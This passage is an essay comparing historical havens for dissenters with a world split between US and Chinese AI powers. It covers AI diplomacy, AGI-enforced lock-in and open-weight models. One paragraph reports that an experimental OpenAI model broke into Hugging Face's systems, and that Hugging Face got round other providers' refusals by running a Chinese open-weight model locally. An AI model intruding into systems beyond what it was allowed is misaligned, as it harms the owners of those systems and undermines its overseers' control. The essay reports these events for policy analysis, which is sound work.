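In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the world's "two AI superpowers are going to start talking" (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). President Trump claimed in September that the United States led China by at least a year, though he had reason to exaggerate (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

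Both countries have several leading developers, but each adds a haven only if it can refuse its own government. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, the company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that OpenAI agreed soon afterwards to let the government approve every customer for its newest model. The government later lifted the restrictions on Fable. It had acted for security reasons, but a government that decides who may use a model could also decide on political grounds.

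The first official AI talks between the United States and China, held in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. People who attended told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. In November 2024, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. They revived the talks in 2026 after Mythos, an AI model that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems, alarmed both governments.

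At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Trump ruled out slowing down or sharing technology. In November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Bessent (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to some advanced chips.

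Press accounts of these meetings mention no agreement about speech or dissidents, so the dialogue is nothing like the Carlsbad Decrees. But shared alarm brought the two governments together within months, as it did in Germany in 1819. In May Bessent said they wanted a "protocol" to keep the most capable models away from "non-state actors", which could mean exile groups as well as terrorists. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi, in Shenzhen, praised the two countries' cooperation in sending back illegal immigrants. Most of these migrants are probably not dissenters, but a dissenter who entered the United States illegally could be among them.

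### Why a host might no longer want refugees

Prussia's rulers took in the Huguenots and the Salzburg Lutherans partly because they needed craftsmen and farmers. If AI systems and robots could do that work, a ruler would gain much less by letting such people in. Prussia had to bring in weavers household by household and wait while they trained apprentices, whereas the owner of a model trained in a trade can run as many copies as the available computers allow.

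Ordinary refugees would lose most from this change. A government might still take in a famous critic to embarrass a rival, as France took in Campanella, or a defector for the secrets he brings. It would gain little prestige from sheltering a farmhand from Salzburg. Some governments would still shelter refugees out of conviction. But when Prussia took in large groups of refugees, it both shared their religion and needed more people, so it is hard to know whether religion alone would have been enough.

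AI researchers may be an exception while people still do much of the work of developing AI. Each power has a strong reason to attract its rivals' researchers and to avoid driving away its own. But such a small group could bargain for their own freedom without winning any for other people. Their government could also forbid them to leave, as Louis XIV forbade the Huguenots.

Kant's argument that repression weakens a ruler abroad holds only while the state's strength comes from what its subjects do. A government that drew most of its income from data centres and automated factories could repress its people without losing much revenue, as some oil-rich governments can now.

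Repression might still make such a government badly informed, because models trained to avoid forbidden subjects may give it worse advice. Pan and Xu found a small sign of this: Chinese models answered questions about Chinese politics less accurately. However, a government could keep an uncensored model for its own officials and give everyone else the censored one.

AI would also affect whether refugees could reach a host and whether the host could protect them. A text can leave a country in seconds if its author can avoid surveillance, but a person still has to cross a border, and most people would live far from a border if there were only a few large powers. An AI power would resist foreign pressure much better than Basel or Geneva did, but a smaller country that relied on an AI power's models might do worse than they did. The American order of June cut off users in countries that had done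 nothing to offend the United States. A country whose hospitals and army ran on American models would hesitate to shelter someone whom the United States wanted back.

### Free rivals and lock-in

The economist Bryan Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* (2008) treats lasting totalitarian rule as a danger to the whole world. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he argues that free countries make such rule harder to sustain. A regime lasts only if its next generation of leaders still believes in it. But while free countries exist, a totalitarian state must let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. Caplan therefore thinks the great political danger is a move towards world government. On Econlib (2008) he gave a 5 per cent chance, which he admitted was a guess, that a totalitarian world government will arise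 within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

Two powers are enough for Caplan's mechanism to work, provided one is free and the other needs to learn from it. If a regime's own AI could do the research that keeps it competitive, its future leaders would need foreign books and colleagues less. AI might also solve the regime's succession problem. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines that Stalin had trained an AI to imitate his personality, then filled the Soviet leadership, police and army with copies of it.

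MacAskill builds on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They define lock-in as a point after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do almost any intellectual work people can, could keep an institution faithful to its original goals for a very long time. In MacAskill's version, a government would train an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, and make every police and military machine obey that constitution. It would store copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reload the original to check whether later versions had changed their goals. A country that could hold on to its share of world power could do all this without ruling any other country.

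Suppose, as in the earlier model, that each ruler has a 90 per cent chance of suppressing a banned idea. Two powers each have five rulers in a century, and each ruler decides independently. If people keep the idea alive in private, the chance that all ten rulers suppress it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If each power instead fixes its first ruler's policy for good, the chance that both suppress the idea is 81 per cent, and it stays there. The Buddhists whom a Tang emperor persecuted in 845 had only to wait until he died the next year, but waiting would not help dissenters under a locked-in government.

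AGI could also enforce treaties. Two powers would agree that all police and military AI in both countries must obey a treaty, and each would inspect the other's systems to check. Such inspections would require much better methods than researchers have now for working out a model's goals from its internal numbers. Revolutions ended the Carlsbad Decrees, but AI bound to a similar agreement might keep enforcing it after a revolution, or stop the revolution. The same technique could also protect dissenters, for example by enforcing a treaty that required both powers to let people leave. MacAskill expects governments to want AI-enforced treaties as a way to avoid war and economic conflict. Dissenters would not be at the negotiations, so their right to leave would depend on a liberal power demanding it.

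MacAskill also considers a world in which defending territory is much easier than conquering it, so that no power can overthrow another. No outsider could then force a host to give up an exile, which would fully satisfy the fourth condition. But a harsh government would be just as safe from conquest. If each power also fixed its own values at home, each country would have a fixed orthodoxy, much as under the Peace of Augsburg. A dissenter's fate would depend on what each power had valued at the start and on whether he could leave.

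He thinks it more likely that one country or alliance will pull far ahead of the rest, because AI that speeds up its own development could turn a small lead into a decisive one. In that case, a world of two AI powers would not last long.

MacAskill raises a possibility that the five conditions don't cover. He expects that most new minds will be AIs, and that their makers will be able to choose their preferences. A government could then fill its territory with citizens designed to approve of it, and would have very few dissenters to suppress.

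### One authority or several rivals

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post that invites grant proposals for the Foresight Institute, argues that people pay too little attention to the dangers of putting one authority in charge of advanced AI. Such an authority could impose its values on everyone permanently, attract ruthless people to the top, and turn one mistake into a global disaster. Rivals who expected such an authority to emerge might attack first. The post concedes that having several competing powers would also be dangerous, because biological and cyber weapons could spread and there could be repeated attempts to take over.

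People who fear a race between AI powers think its dangers outweigh the loss of refuges. The wars between early modern Europe's rival states killed millions, and a comparable war with modern weapons could kill far more, including dissenters who had found refuge with a rival power.

The post favours a world much more dispersed than one of two or three powers, with many AI systems, companies and public institutions cooperating under shared rules. It treats a few governments with nationalised AI projects as an intermediate case. Its arguments for diversity therefore give weaker support to a world of two powers, which could have both few refuges and a serious risk of war.

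A defender of a single authority can reply that its constitution could protect dissent, and that AGI could make the protection last. MacAskill suggests that if the United States wins the race and builds the American founders' liberal values into AGI-enforced institutions, those values might survive for an extremely long time. This is a good answer to the objection that a ruler can always withdraw a promise of toleration, as Louis XIV did by revoking the Edict of Nantes.

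However, permanent enforcement would also preserve the constitution's mistakes. One objection to world government, made in an article published by the Cato Institute, is that people harmed by its policies could not "vote with their feet". The Anabaptists could at least look for someone in Moravia to take them in, whereas a group left out of a world constitution would have nowhere to go, and nobody could try a different rule elsewhere to see whether it worked better.

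A world constitution that reliably protected free speech would still be better for dissenters than two harsh powers. The main difficulty is getting one, because whoever won the race for AI would have to give up the power to silence critics just when nobody could force them to.

### Are open-weight models like foreign presses?

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with suitable computers can download and run the model, and neither the developer nor a government can take it back. The obvious comparison is with the presses outside France. Galileo's last book and *Doctor Zhivago* both survived because a copy had crossed a border, and a copy of a model can cross one far more easily.

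An American company has already used a Chinese model to get around a refusal. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* describes how an experimental OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with models run by other companies, but they blocked the work, so it used a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, where the developer had no way to stop it.

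But investigating a break-in isn't dissent, and the comparison with presses is weaker for political critics inside China. Webster (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026) thinks Chinese officials are probably right not to fear open-weight models. The strongest ones can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, and Chinese developers build some political restrictions into the weights. A critic who used such a model to write a pamphlet would still have to distribute it on platforms that verify users' identities and monitor their posts. A foreign press, by contrast, printed whatever an author sent, and its agents helped smuggle the copies back.

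A model also becomes less useful as newer ones appear, whereas a banned book is still as readable after twenty years. A dissenter with an old model may be trying to evade a censor with a new one. How far open models lag behind depends on the task. Dawn reports that GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, performed nearly as well as the best American models on several tests in 2026. Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, trailed leading Western models by a wide margin on cybersecurity tests, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. An older model may be good enough for translating a book or disguising an author's style.

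The supply of new open models is also much easier to cut off than the supply of banned books was. Printers worked under many different governments along France's borders, but *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* notes that Chinese companies make practically all the up-to-date open models. An American whose government has cut off his access to the best closed models can turn to these as long as Beijing allows their release. A Chinese dissident would want an open model made outside China without Chinese censorship, and few of those are up to date.

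Neither government has closed this channel. In a July 2026 speech, Xi called for AI to be open but also secure and controllable, and Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. That month Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. The White House reportedly prefers to ban particular Chinese models rather than all of them. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) reports that by mid-October the United States had not put Chinese developers on its trade blacklist over claims that they had copied American models.

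Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, expects that if models as capable as Mythos are dangerous, China will not want them to be open either. The two governments could then stop the release of the most capable open models without discussing it, because both would fear the same danger. People could keep using the copies they already had, but governments and their favoured companies would have better models.
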